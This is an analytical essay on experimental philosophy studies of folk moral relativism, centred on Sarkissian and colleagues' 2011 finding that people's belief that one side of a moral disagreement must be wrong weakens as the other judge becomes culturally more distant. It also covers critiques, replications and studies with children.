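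Quintelier and colleagues warn against concluding that either kind of relativism is more common. An agent can also judge his own act, so someone who seems to defer to Horace as the killer may be deferring to him as someone judging the act. Still, if even half of the apparent agent relativists are genuine, the disagreement task misclassifies a sizeable group. The 2011 ratings would then underestimate relativism in general but remain a fairly good guide to appraiser relativism.

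### Are the students relativists about everything?

Study 5 addressed what the researchers call "mad-dog" relativism, which applies to science, history and mathematics as well as to morality. If students think that two people who disagree about anything can both be right, their answers don't show that they see morality differently from other subjects.

The high ratings for Sam in New York had already ruled out the simplest version of this explanation. A more plausible version is that people say "both could be right" about any topic if a judge is exotic enough.

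Eighty-eight philosophy students at Duke University read the description of the Mamilons. Half of them considered two moral disagreements between a Mamilon and a classmate. One was about Jason, who robs his employer, the Red Cross, to pay for a second holiday. The other was about Emily, who promises to take a friend's sick child to hospital for an important operation but decides to go shopping instead. The other half of the students considered two factual disagreements. In one, the classmate thinks pasta consists of flour, water and eggs, while the Mamilon thinks it grows on trees and that farmers called "Pastafarians" harvest it every five years. In the other, the classmate thinks Napoleon rode into battle on a horse, while the Mamilon thinks he flew in by helicopter.

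The average rating was 5.5 (standard deviation 1.84) for the factual disagreements and 3.3 (1.99) for the moral ones, a significant difference (p < .001). This gap of 2.2 points is as large as the gap between the ratings for Sam and the Pentar in New York. So the presence of a Mamilon doesn't make students relativists about everything, which seems to me to answer this part of the worry.

Study 5 can't show whether cultural distance affects only moral disagreements. It included neither Sam nor Pentar, so we don't know how the students would have rated the disagreement if a fellow student had believed in the helicopter. If that rating would have been close to 7, then distance lowered the factual ratings too, just by less. A rating of 5.5 is oddly low for a dispute about whether pasta grows on trees, and may mean that some students misunderstood the question.

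The moral average of 3.3 is also about a point lower than the Mamilon ratings from New York and Charleston, where the scenarios involved killing and stabbing. The researchers don't comment on this difference. Duke students may be more relativist than the other participants, or people may find it easier to be relativists about theft and broken promises than about murder.

The choice of factual claims also matters, because Duke students don't doubt, for example, that Napoleon had no helicopter. AJ Durwin, another commenter on Knobe's essay, suspected that people give relativist answers when they feel unsure or know that a question is controversial, and pointed out that some 15% to 30% of the Princeton students had treated claims about human evolution as mere opinion. Durwin thought students feel less sure about the Mamilons because they don't know how much suffering a killing would cause in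 such an unfamiliar society, and proposed telling participants about the suffering and the society's reaction to see whether fewer gave relativist answers. Sarkissian and colleagues didn't do this, and they didn't include a contested factual question, which would have been a fairer comparison than the pasta.

A different commenter thought that the students might be interpreting the two judges' words differently. In Britain, to table a motion is to put it forward for discussion now, whereas in America it is to postpone it. A British woman who thinks "the chair tabled the motion" and an American who thinks "the chair did not table the motion" can therefore both be right about the same meeting, even though what happened there is an objective matter. Similarly, students might take a Mamilon's "permissible" to mean something like "allowed by our customs", in which case the two judges would not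 be contradicting each other. Study 5 does little to rule this out, because it is far less natural to suppose that a Mamilon who says "helicopter" means a horse.

The commenter suggested a better control, in which the only rocks on the Pentars' planet are giant translucent crystals, and a classmate and a Pentar disagree about whether a dull grey pebble is a rock. If students say that both could be right about the pebble as often as they say it about Horace, their answers about Horace are probably about what words mean rather than about morality. None of the six studies includes a control like this.

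### What did "wrong" mean to the students?

When Sarkissian and colleagues asked whether one of the judges must be "wrong", they meant that the judge's opinion was not true. But they saw that a student could take "wrong" to mean that the judge had drawn an unreasonable conclusion from the evidence available to him. Philosophers call this an epistemic reading because it concerns knowledge and justification. A student who reads the word this way and denies that one of the judges must be wrong is only saying that both have sensible grounds for their opinions, which a moral realist can also accept.

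In Study 6, another 90 philosophy students at Duke read about the Mamilons and then about either the moral or the factual cases from Study 5. Half rated the statement that at least one of the two beliefs "must be incorrect". The others rated the statement that at least one of the two people "must not have good reason" for their belief. The average ratings were as follows.

| Topic of the disagreement | At least one belief must be incorrect | At least one person must lack good reason |
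|---|---|---|
| Moral (Jason, Emily) | 2.93 | 4.4 |
| Factual (pasta, Napoleon) | 4.67 | 3.0 |

If the students had understood "incorrect" as "unreasonable", the two columns should look alike, but they go in opposite directions (the interaction is significant at p = .002). I think this is good evidence that when students said both moral opinions could be correct, they didn't mean that both were reasonable.

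The answers about good reasons are strange, however. Students leaned towards saying that both moral opinions could be correct, but also that one of the two people had no good reason for his or her opinion. No student answered both questions, so this combination of group averages may not describe any one student. Still, if the Mamilon's opinion about Jason is true because it fits the standards of the Mamilons, those standards would seem to give him an excellent reason to hold it. Perhaps the students took "no good reason" as a moral criticism, since there is no good reason to think it fine to rob the Red Cross. In that case the question measured their disapproval of the Mamilon's opinion, not their view of his evidence. The researchers say that other stories might have produced a very different pattern.

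Pölzler's *How to Measure Moral Realism* (2018) distinguishes epistemic questions about whether people know a moral claim, have good reason to believe it or feel certain of it. He thinks some of the Princeton students may have chosen "surely mistaken" just because they were sure of their own opinion. Study 6 covers good reasons but not certainty. The 2011 question also included the words "could actually be correct", and Pölzler notes that talk of possibility can be epistemic too, as in "for all I know, he could be right". I doubt many students thought this about Horace, though it is easier to imagine for milder acts.

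"Wrong" can also mean "morally wrong". Tad Brennan observed in the comments on Knobe's essay that it is hard to tell people in English that they are wrong without seeming to condemn them. A student might think the Mamilon's judgment is false but avoid saying he "is wrong", because that sounds like blaming him. Brennan suggested replacing the word with "mistaken" or "has a false belief".

In a reply that the National Humanities Center's *Comments on* (2010) dates to 19 December, Knobe said the researchers had run a study with the word "incorrect" and had found "exactly the same key result". He must have meant Study 6, and he overstated what it found. The key result of the 2011 paper is that ratings fall from Sam to the Mamilon to the Pentar, and Study 6 included only a Mamilon. It did reproduce the difference between moral and factual disagreements.

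But Knobe could have given a better reply. If Brennan is right, students should be readier to call a belief "incorrect" than to call a person "wrong", since "incorrect" sounds less like blame. The students in Studies 5 and 6 took introductory philosophy at the same university and read the same description and the same moral cases. The average rating was 3.3 with "wrong" and 2.93 with "incorrect", which is, if anything, a change in the opposite direction. The second group had only about 22 students, though, so a modest effect of the kind Brennan describes could have gone unnoticed.

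There is also some evidence that the fall in ratings doesn't depend on the word. In the graphs for both Charleston studies, the researchers word the statement as "At least one must be mistaken", and Sousa and colleagues also quote it with "mistaken". But the text of the 2011 paper says that the questions in Study 3 were identical to those in Study 1, so it isn't certain which word the students saw. If they did read "mistaken", they were answering one of the questions Brennan proposed, and their ratings still fell as the judge became more foreign.

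Replacing "wrong" leaves another ambiguity. In the Rococar story, only 8% of participants said that it was morally permissible for Horace to kill his child, yet 46% said that the Pentar who called it permissible was saying something true. An appraiser relativist would give this pair of answers, but so would someone who thought the Pentar was accurately reporting his own people's rules, and that person might be a realist. Quintelier and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in an earlier experiment and added "according to you" to their questions, which evidently didn't remove it. "Incorrect" has the same problem as "wrong", because an accurate report about Pentar rules is correct.

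### What the six studies didn't test

The 2011 study did not rule out several explanations of the effect of cultural distance. One is that students don't like to criticise foreign cultures, and the researchers' only response to this worry was the Singapore sample. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a related explanation, that people give relativist answers to signal tolerance.

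Pinillos suggested that fear might be involved. An ordinary student who sees nothing wrong with killing a child is frightening, while a Pentar with the same opinion is too remote to frighten anyone. People might insist that someone is wrong partly because relativism would seem to legitimize an opinion that scares them. Another commenter had a similar idea, based on Mackie's speculation that people treat norms as objective in order to enforce them. Enforcement matters more with neighbours than with isolated tribes or aliens, so people would insist on one right answer mainly when they might have to live with whoever disagrees. The commenter predicted that participants would call the alien mistaken if the disagreement were about whether aliens may invade Earth and slaughter humans.

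Both ideas fit the interaction in Study 4, where ratings were highest when everyone in the story was local. They would also explain why the Pentar got the lowest ratings of all, which politeness explains less well. But Sarkissian and colleagues didn't measure what the students felt, or whether they imagined ever meeting the judge. They also didn't measure how seriously the students considered the judge's point of view, so they didn't test their own explanation directly either. The main independent support for it comes from correlations in other studies, such as the finding that relativists are better at explaining why someone might disagree with them.

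Cihan Baran, another commenter, thought that students might be excusing the Mamilon and the Pentar because they grew up in societies where they couldn't have learned better. Excusing someone assumes that he is wrong, so the students would be realists. Study 6 counts somewhat against this explanation. People who excuse an opinion would normally grant that the person had some reason for it, and the students leaned towards denying that.

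The explanation that worries me most is that the students didn't think the two judges were talking about the same act. Brian Leiter raised a version of this in 2010 with a story from Herodotus, told from memory. The Greeks were appalled to learn that the Egyptians ate their dead. But both peoples believed that the living must help the souls of the dead on their way, and the Egyptians also believed that a soul couldn't leave until someone had eaten the body. They disagreed about a fact rather than morality, so a Greek realist could think the Egyptians were right about their duties. Leiter wondered whether the descriptions of the Mamilons and the Pentars had suggested something similar to the students.

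Sousa and colleagues point out that the story about the stabbing doesn't say that the passer-by is innocent or unwilling. An American judge will assume he is both, but students might suppose that a Mamilon pictures a ritual to which the victim has consented, or the punishment of a criminal. Each judge could then be right about the act he has in mind, and the more foreign the judge, the more likely he is to have a different act in mind. Study 4 specified where the act took place and who did it, but not what kind of act the Mamilon or the Pentar thought it was. When Sousa and colleagues repeated the study, they checked this by asking participants what they thought the distant judge had in mind.

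## Has the pattern been found again?

Other researchers had repeated the study before Sousa and colleagues did. In 2018, a large project on the reliability of experimental philosophy reported on attempts by 20 research teams in eight countries to reproduce 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the findings held up. The project included the 2011 study by Sarkissian and colleagues, and the researcher who repeated it found the same effect in the same direction and called the attempt a success. A public atlas of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 2011 study, but it omits the one by Sousa and colleagues.

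That verdict shows that the ratings fell again, but not how far. The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from researchers who used the 2011 stories to study their own question.

### Online participants and the word "incorrect"

In 2018 Justin Khoo, a philosopher at MIT, and Knobe, who had worked on the 2011 study, published *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*. It reports three experiments with about a thousand people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiments tested a common argument in the philosophy of language. When one person says that an act was wrong and another answers "No, it wasn't", they disagree, and many philosophers have inferred that their claims can't both be true. Khoo and Knobe suspected that this inference fails. It fails outside morality, for example when one friend says "Let's get a coffee"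 and the other says "No, let's get a beer". They disagree, but neither has said anything true or false. So Khoo and Knobe asked some participants whether one of two speakers must be incorrect, and asked others whether the speakers disagree.

In the first experiment, 248 people read about Dylan, the man who tests his new knife on a passer-by. In one version, Sam is discussing the stabbing with a classmate and says that Dylan "didn't do anything morally wrong". Jim, who has been listening, interrupts to say, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In the other two versions, Jim interrupts two members of an Amazonian tribe or two extraterrestrials. Some participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two judgments "must be incorrect". The others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the other speaker's claim by saying "No".

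The appropriateness of saying "No" may not be a good measure of disagreement, so in the second experiment, with 521 people, the researchers removed "No" from Jim's reply. Instead of asking about rejection, they asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "In making the claims they do, Jim and Sam disagree." The table compares the average ratings with those from 2011.

| Study | Statement rated | Sam | Member of the tribe | Extraterrestrial |
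|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, New York | At least one must be wrong | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, Charleston | At least one must be wrong | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Khoo and Knobe, experiment 1 | At least one must be incorrect | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Khoo and Knobe, experiment 2 | At least one must be incorrect | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Khoo and Knobe, experiment 1 | Saying "No" was appropriate | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
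| Khoo and Knobe, experiment 2 | The two disagree | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The ratings for "incorrect" fall in the same order as the 2011 ratings for "wrong". The participants were older than the 2011 students (28 on average in the first experiment and 36 in the second), and they read about a conversation rather than about two people who hold opinions separately. These experiments supply the evidence that Knobe lacked in 2010, when he told Tad Brennan that the word "incorrect" gave the same key result.

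The drop was smaller than in New York, however. The average fell by 1.3 points from Sam to the extraterrestrial in the first experiment and by 1.2 in the second, compared with 2.2 among the New York students. The standard deviation was roughly 2 in all three groups, so the effect shrank from about one standard deviation to about 0.6. The change of population or wording could be responsible. The first published estimate of an effect is also often too high, because researchers are more likely to publish and follow up strong results.

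The evidence for a drop from Sam to the tribe member is weaker than the evidence for the full drop from Sam to the extraterrestrial. In the first experiment, the difference between Sam and the extraterrestrial was significant (p < .05), but neither of the two smaller steps was (p > .3 for both). That is weak evidence against the smaller steps, because only about 38 people answered the question about incorrectness in each version, and a test on groups of that size could easily miss a difference of 0.7 points. The groups in the second experiment were more than twice as large. Khoo and Knobe don't report a separate test of the "incorrect" ratings there, but a rough calculation from the averages and group sizes suggests that the drop from Sam to the extraterrestrial is well beyond chance (a t value of nearly 4). The step from Sam to the tribe member would probably be significant too (about 2.2),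 but the step from the tribe member to the extraterrestrial would not (about 1.6). The step from Sam to the tribe member was 0.7 points in both experiments, and the matching step in New York and Charleston was about one point, so the effect of belonging to a different human culture is probably real and fairly modest.

Ratings of disagreement hardly changed with the speaker's background. People rated it about as appropriate for Jim to say "No" to an extraterrestrial (5.4) as to Sam (5.6), and they thought he disagreed with both. Khoo and Knobe conclude that people recognise moral disagreements in which neither side has to be incorrect, and they build a theory of moral language that allows for such cases.

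This conclusion calls for some caution. Each person answered only one of the two questions, so the experiments show a gap between two groups, not that the same person holds both opinions. The two statements also differ in strength. The story makes it obvious that Jim and Sam disagree, whereas "must be incorrect" is a strong claim, and in the second experiment people rated it lower even for Sam (5.4 against 6.0, p = .02). Only a gap that widens with distance is therefore evidence that background matters to one question and not to the other. The gap did widen, from 0.5 to 1.6 points in the first experiment and from 0.6 to 1.6 in the second, but the widening was not statistically significant either time (p = .12 and p = .056). Combining the two p values by a standard method gives about .04, just under the usual threshold.

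In the second experiment, too, participants on average did not deny that someone must be incorrect when the speaker was an extraterrestrial, with a mean answer of 4.2, slightly above the midpoint. But participants were randomly assigned to the questions, and most of those asked about disagreement said that Jim and the extraterrestrial disagree. So a fair number of people must think both that the two disagree and that neither has to be incorrect.

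These answers also weaken the worry that participants in 2011 thought the two judges were talking past each other. If Kara in Australia says "It's raining here" and Tim in Boston says it isn't raining in Boston, nobody would say that they disagree, and it would be odd for Tim to answer "No". If participants had thought that the extraterrestrial had some other act in mind, or meant something else by "wrong", they should have rated disagreement lower for the extraterrestrial than for Sam, but their ratings were barely lower. Some worry remains because people sometimes call a dispute a disagreement even when it is only about words.

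Khoo and Knobe consider another explanation for the low ratings, that participants judged what a speaker implied rather than what he literally said. For example, if someone says that John ate some of the cookies when he ate them all, a listener may object even though the sentence is literally true. But this kind of implication leads people to call a true claim incorrect, which would raise the ratings. Implication could explain low ratings only if participants thought one claim was false, hesitated to call it incorrect because it implied something true, and still wanted it rejected. That is possible, but it is hard to see why anyone would reason that way about a stabbing.

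In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether the gap between the two questions is specific to morality. They gave 299 people a moral or a factual version of a story about Pentars. In the moral version, a Pentar denied that Dylan had done anything wrong. In the factual version, a Pentar named Zog claimed that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter, and Jim interrupted to say that Napoleon never did. For the stabbing, people rated the appropriateness of "No" at 5.1 on average and the claim that someone must be incorrect at 3.7 (p < .001). For the helicopter, the averages were 5.6 and 5.2, and the difference was not significant (p = .18). The gap was significantly larger for the moral claim (p < .05), so a strange speaker doesn't by itself make people doubt that someone is incorrect. This agrees with the fifth study in Sarkissian et al. (2011), which compared disagreements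 with Mamilons about robbery and about pasta.

The helicopter result also shows that 7 is not a realistic benchmark for a belief that only one side can be right. An average of 5.2 is low for a dispute in which one side is flatly mistaken, and the standard deviation of 2.2 means that many people circled numbers near the bottom. Some must have misread the question, or thought it broad-minded to say "both could actually be correct" about anything. Beebe's students in Buffalo likewise said that one person must be mistaken in only 64% of their answers about factual claims, such as whether New York City is further north than Los Angeles or whether the number of stars is even. The online participants gave Sam's defence of the stabbing 5.1 and 5.4, about the same as the helicopter, so when the disagreement was between two students, they treated the moral question much like a question of fact.

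### Children and the puppet from Noxo

All of these participants were adults. In *Children's developing metaethical judgments*, Schmidt, Gonzalez-Cabrera and Tomasello (2017) adapted the 2011 task for 136 children in a German city: 48 aged four, 40 aged six and 48 aged nine. Of the studies of children covered here, only this one varied who was disagreeing as well as what they disagreed about.

The children watched short films with puppets. In the moral films, a puppet announced that she was going to tear up another puppet's drawing or pull another's hair very hard. In the physical films, a puppet announced that she would turn a stone into a real elephant or pour milk from an empty bottle. Each film stopped before she acted. Two puppets in the room then commented on it. Max, who came from the child's own area, always said that the act was wrong or that it wouldn't work. The other puppet said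 that it was okay or that it would work. For half of the children, this other puppet was Tom, who was also local. For the rest, it was Bontakon, a worm-like creature from a distant planet called Noxo, where people eat grass, hate ice cream, never sleep and don't live in houses. An experimenter asked each child who was right, and then whether only one could be right or both could.

Nine-year-olds said that both judges could be right about the moral films significantly more often when the second judge was Bontakon than when it was Tom (p = .011). Schmidt and colleagues found no such effect in the four- and six-year-olds, who mostly said that only one judge could be right in either case. For the physical films, the judge's origin made no significant difference at any age. The researchers also varied whether the puppets in the films were local or extraterrestrial, but this had no reliable effect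 on the answers about morality. Similarly, the agent's nationality had little effect in the fourth study of Sarkissian et al. (2011).

Every child heard about life on Noxo before one of the puppets left the table, regardless of which judge stayed. Merely thinking about another way of life therefore can't explain the difference among the nine-year-olds. It mattered to them that the creature from Noxo was making the judgment. Politeness towards foreign cultures also seems an unlikely motive for a nine-year-old responding to a worm that approves of hair-pulling.

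The odds of a "both" answer were about 24 times higher for Bontakon, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to about 270. Even with Bontakon as judge, the nine-year-olds said "both" in fewer than 40% of cases. The paper's summary suggests that the effect appears only at nine, but the results don't establish this. Although the effect was significant at nine and not at four or six, the test of whether it differed between ages was far from significant (p = .30).

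The youngest children's answers are hard to use. In 27% of the moral films, the four-year-olds said that the puppet who approved of tearing up the drawing or pulling hair was right, compared with 1% for the six-year-olds. That puppet always sat nearer to the child, so some four-year-olds may have just pointed to the closest one.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that older children have learned to consider where an odd opinion comes from, including the group and preferences of the person who holds it, a skill that develops between about six and eleven. Sarkissian and colleagues explained their adult results in a similar way, but neither team measured the skill. A study could measure it by giving each child a separate test of perspective taking and checking whether the score predicts answers about Bontakon better than age does.

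### What else changes the answers?

Other researchers have used the same kind of question without varying the judges' cultures, so their results can't confirm the effect of cultural distance. They do show how easily other factors change the answers, and therefore how much the 2011 effect stands out.

People's answers depend heavily on the moral issue, as Goodwin and Darley had found with Princeton students. *Can only one person be right?* (Heiphetz and Young, 2016) reports the same pattern in early childhood, from three studies that each tested around 80 to 140 American children aged four to six and a group of adults. In the first two studies, participants considered pairs of people who disagreed, and the pairs shown to the children matched in race, gender and approximate age. Some disagreements had an obvious answer, such as whether it is better to share with someone or to pull someone's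 hair. Others did not, such as whether it is worse to spit at someone or to slap someone's face, or whether it is better to help with a project or to make cookies.

Participants of all ages chose the "only one" answer more often when the disagreement had an obvious answer. The difference was larger in adults; in the first study, where the harder question concerned two bad acts, it was 1.34 standard deviations for adults and 0.81 for children. Children gave the "only one" answer more often than adults to every kind of question except plain matters of fact, on which the two groups did not differ. No adult in the first study said that only one person could be right about the cookies or the other pairs of good deeds.

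These harder questions have a flaw. A person who believes in moral truth might think that helping with a project and making cookies are equally good. Both people in the story would then be mistaken, but the person might still answer "both can be right" to mean that neither has a better case. In the third study, Heiphetz and Young used dilemmas whose options are less likely to seem equally good, such as whether a girl named Violet should steal medicine that her sick mother needs and her family can't afford. The same pattern appeared again, with a difference of 1.75 standard deviations in adults and 0.70 in children.

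The researchers also asked participants which of the two people they liked more. Adults were more willing than children to say that both could be right, but they also more strongly preferred the person who agreed with them. Neither age group showed a consistent link between the two answers. Evidently, people can say that both sides could be right without feeling neutral about them, which matters for any explanation that treats relativist answers as a form of tolerance.

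Answers also vary with age among adults. Beebe reports that a survey he ran with David Sackris, of about 2,500 people aged 12 to 88, found fewer objectivist answers during the college years than earlier or later in life. The participants in all six 2011 studies were college students, so the averages probably understate how often people in general say that someone must be wrong, but this doesn't affect the comparison between judges. In a 2021 review, Beebe also lists a survey he conducted with colleagues in 2015, which covered the United States, China, Poland and Ecuador, among the studies whose results may point to a variable commitment to objectivism. That survey varied where the participants lived but not where the judges in the story came from, so it doesn't test whether the 2011 effect exists outside the United States. The main evidence on that still comes from Singapore and the German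 city.

Answers also depend on how the question presents the person who disagrees. The Buffalo students had given more objectivist answers when that person was a named student at their own university rather than "someone". Beebe attributed this to concreteness, but conceded that belonging to the same group could instead explain it. Students may feel some pressure to take a fellow student's opinion seriously. A further study with 360 online participants separates the two explanations a little better. Participants learned that a man named Mark held some controversial opinion, for instance that it is permissible to lie for a friend accused of murder. If they disagreed with him, they said whether both could be correct. Without a picture of Mark, 46% of the answers were that one must be mistaken. With a picture, the share was between 60% and 67%, with no significant difference between faces that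 looked trustworthy, untrustworthy, dominant, submissive or neutral.

Nobody told these participants that Mark belonged to their group, so concreteness is the more likely explanation, though they may have assumed that he was much like themselves. If a vivid description by itself makes people more inclined to say that someone must be mistaken, then the descriptions of the Mamilon and the Pentar in the 2011 study worked against the effect of cultural distance, which had to be large enough to outweigh them.

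In another experiment, Beebe varied how the person holding the opinion behaved. Participants read about the head of a company that either protects or pollutes the environment, who thinks that harming the environment is, or is not, morally wrong. They then considered someone who disagreed. About 66% of answers were that one of the two must be mistaken when the company polluted, compared with about 49% when it protected the environment (p < .05). The share was highest, at 75%, for a polluter who saw nothing wrong with pollution. These figures are uncertain because the experiment had only 160 participants in four groups. But if bad conduct in a judge makes people more objectivist, the Pentars, who kill their own kind, should have received higher ratings than Sam, and they received the lowest. The fall in ratings in the 2011 study is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of describing the Pentars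 as murderous.

Participants' aims can also change their answers. In *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues put pairs of people who actually disagreed into an online chat room to argue about three controversial topics for four minutes each. The moderator told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that their task was to outperform the other person, and told other pairs that it was highly cooperative and that they should learn as much as they could. After each argument, the participants privately rated a statement adapted from the 2011 question: "Given that people have opposite views, at least one side must be wrong."

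The 130 participants gave an average rating of 4.24 after competing and 3.39 after cooperating, a difference of half a standard deviation (p < .01). A separate group of 100 people who rated the same topics without arguing averaged 4.44, about the same as those who competed. So trying to learn from an opponent seems to lower the ratings, while trying to win seems to have little effect on them.

Fisher and colleagues then asked 213 other people to write down their position for a reader they expected to compete or cooperate with, though no exchange took place. The difference was smaller but remained (4.76 against 4.33, p = .03). The competitors were no more confident in their opinions than the cooperators, and independent raters found the two sets of essays equally one-sided. This makes it less likely that the competitors had simply convinced themselves of their own side.

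The arguments in the chat room were about the kind of issue on which Americans disagree with their neighbours. This was the only study in the group that pitted real opponents against each other, and its effect was nearly as large as that of replacing a fellow student with an extraterrestrial in the online versions of the 2011 study. It also complicates the 2011 researchers' explanation that people become more relativist as they take other perspectives seriously. Someone trying to learn from an opponent would seem to be doing that, yet Fisher and colleagues report that a further experiment ruled out perspective taking as the source of the difference. Either people can reach relativist answers in more than one way, or considering another person's point of view matters less than the 2011 researchers supposed.

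## Does the result refute the claim that people are uniformly realists?

Several objections to the 2011 study concern what its question measures. Suppose the question works as intended, so that people give high ratings when they believe two opposed moral judgments can't both be true, and low ratings when they believe both can be. We would still need to be careful in saying what the ratings show about realism.

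### From the ratings to the conclusion

The argument against uniform realism goes as follows.

1. A realist thinks that whether an act is wrong doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. So if two people judge the same act in opposite ways, at least one of them is mistaken, wherever they come from.
2. If ordinary people treat moral questions this way, they should agree that someone must be wrong as readily about a classmate and a Pentar as about two classmates. The average rating should be about the same in all three versions of the story.
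3. The New York students' average rating was 5.4 when the second judge was Sam, 4.4 when it was the Mamilon and 3.2 when it was the Pentar.
4. Chance decided which version each student read, and gaps this large hardly ever arise by chance, so the judge's background must have changed the answers.
5. Many of the students therefore don't treat even the killing of a child for his looks as a question with one answer for every judge, and the uniform realism claim is false.

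Step 2 predicts that the three average ratings will be equal, whatever their level. Some people give low ratings even to disagreements about pasta or Napoleon, for reasons unrelated to relativism. Those reasons would lower all three averages by about the same amount, which wouldn't affect the argument. They would weaken it only if they had a larger effect when the judge was stranger, for instance because the Pentars confused people more than Sam did. That probably didn't happen much, since Khoo and Knobe's participants still averaged 5.2 when the dispute was with a Pentar about Napoleon's helicopter.

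We can calculate a minimum for the "many" in step 5. On a scale from 1 to 7, nobody's answer can fall by more than 6 points. For the average to fall by 2.2 points, at least 2.2/6 of the students, or 37%, must have been people who would rate the Pentar lower than Sam. The true share is surely higher, because this minimum assumes that each of them would go all the way from 7 to 1. Sampling error could bring the minimum down to about a quarter, and the smaller drops in the online versions imply a minimum of about a fifth. Sarkissian allows defenders of folk realism some outliers, but this group is too large to count as outliers.

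### What each position predicts

The result is evidence against uniform realism, but it doesn't show that the students who gave high ratings to Sam are realists. The table shows how supporters of three positions should answer. The entries for cultural relativism are based on the assumption that most Mamilons and most Pentars share the opinion of the judge in the story. The table omits noncognitivism and error theory because none of the task's answers expresses their supporters' views.

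| Position | Classmate and Sam | Classmate and Mamilon | Classmate and Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | One must be wrong | One must be wrong | One must be wrong |
| Cultural relativism | One must be wrong | Both can be right | Both can be right |
| Individual subjectivism | Both can be right | Both can be right | Both can be right |
| Average rating in New York | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

When both judges are classmates, realists and cultural relativists give the same answer, as Pölzler pointed out about the earlier studies. A high rating for Sam is therefore evidence only against individual subjectivism.

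The change from one version to the next is more informative. Cultural relativists should change their answer when the judge changes, but realists and individual subjectivists should not. The drop therefore counts equally against the claims that everyone is a realist and that everyone is an individual subjectivist.

But the ratings don't fit cultural relativism perfectly either. If all the students were cultural relativists, the average should fall once, between Sam and the Mamilon, and then stay level. Instead it fell by 1.0 and then by another 1.2. One explanation is that the students weren't sure what other Mamilons think about killing children, but were surer about a species that turns its own dead into pentagons. Another is that people treat the matter as one of degree. Khoo and Knobe point out that if people evaluate each claim by the norms of the speaker's culture, their ratings should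 keep falling as the cultures grow further apart. A third is that the students held different views, which the averages combine.

### What an average of 4.4 can hide

If 60% of the students who read about the Mamilon had circled 6 and 40% had circled 2, the mean would have been 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. Each 6 lies 1.6 above that mean and each 2 lies 2.4 below it, so the standard deviation would have been √(0.6 × 1.6² + 0.4 × 2.4²) ≈ 1.96. The reported mean and standard deviation were 4.4 and 2.05, close to what one would see if the students had split into two camps, each fairly sure of its answer.

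They are just as close to what one would see if the answers had spread along the whole scale.

| Share of students circling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 4.4 | 1.96 |
| Spread along the scale | 11% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 4.4 | 1.98 |

These two groups of students would have very different views of morality. In the first, everyone has a definite opinion and most sound like realists, while in the second, many are hesitant and some may never have thought about the matter. Sarkissian and colleagues describe the students who read about the Mamilon as "approximately at the midpoint", which is true of their average but could be false of every student.

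At least one student in eight must have given Sam a rating below the midpoint of 4. If nobody had, a mean of 5.4 would have allowed a standard deviation of at most 1.5, but the actual one was 2.15. So a minority leaned towards saying that two classmates could both be right about Horace and Dylan, as individual subjectivists would. Some of them may have misread the question, because the ratings for pasta and Napoleon contain a similar minority.

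A mixed population could produce all three New York averages. Suppose that everyone who thinks one judge must be wrong circles 6, and everyone else circles 2. The averages then imply that 85% of students say someone must be wrong in Sam's case, 60% in the Mamilon's and 30% in the Pentar's. If nobody moves towards objectivism as the judge's culture becomes less familiar, 30% of the students answer as realists throughout, 15% answer as individual subjectivists throughout, and 55% change their answer somewhere between Sam and the Pentar. The choice of 6 and 2 is arbitrary, and other choices give other shares. But this model matches the published averages exactly, so they are compatible with a population in which nearly a third are consistent realists.

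### What Study 3 adds, and what it leaves out

The argument so far compares different people, but in Charleston the same 61 students rated all three judges, and their averages fell from 5.2 to 4.3 to 3.7. By the same reasoning as before, the total drop of 1.5 points means that at least a quarter of these students gave the Pentar a lower rating than Sam, with both cases in front of them. So the variation can't come entirely from some people always answering as realists and others always answering as relativists.

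Sarkissian and colleagues go further, writing that students who have answered as relativists about one judge will readily insist, about another, that someone is mistaken. Averages can't show how many students did this. On the model with 6s and 2s, about 38% of the Charleston students switched sides, 42% always said that someone must be wrong, and 20% never said so. But the averages would be the same if every student had moved down by a point and a half. A student who gives Sam a 7 and the Pentar a 5.5 has become less sure that someone must be wrong but hasn't become a relativist.

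Looking at each student's three ratings together would settle this. A student who circled 7, 7 and 7 answered as a realist, one who circled 1, 1 and 1 as an individual subjectivist, and one who circled 7, 1 and 1 as a cultural relativist. The sequence 7, 7, 1 would suit someone who thinks that all human beings share a moral standard that doesn't bind other species. The 2011 paper reports only averages, so readers can't tell how common each sequence was.

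The claim that people are uniformly realists fails whether two in five people are realists or nobody is quite a realist. Which of these is true matters a great deal to anyone who wants to replace the claim, because they describe ordinary morality very differently.

### Why do the answers shift?

Sarkissian and colleagues attribute the shift to people engaging with radically different ways of life. They think such research should investigate what leads people towards objectivism or relativism, rather than count the objectivists.

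The explanation leaves open what people believed before anyone prompted them. Mentioning Australia only reminds people of what they already know about the seasons. If mentioning the Pentar works the same way, the students were cultural relativists all along, and that one view produced both their answer about Sam and their answer about the Pentar. Sarkissian develops this reading in his 2016 overview with an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. A host who tells a returning hiker to help himself to whatever is in the fridge doesn't need to add that he may not load the food into his car, because both take that limit for granted. Moral standards that everyone present shares may go unstated in the same way.

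But the 2011 paper's abstract also denies that people have a fixed commitment to objectivism, and its conclusion compares morality with free will and personal identity, where the researchers think different psychological processes pull people's intuitions in conflicting directions. If the same is true of morality, the students had no stable view for the Pentar case to reveal.

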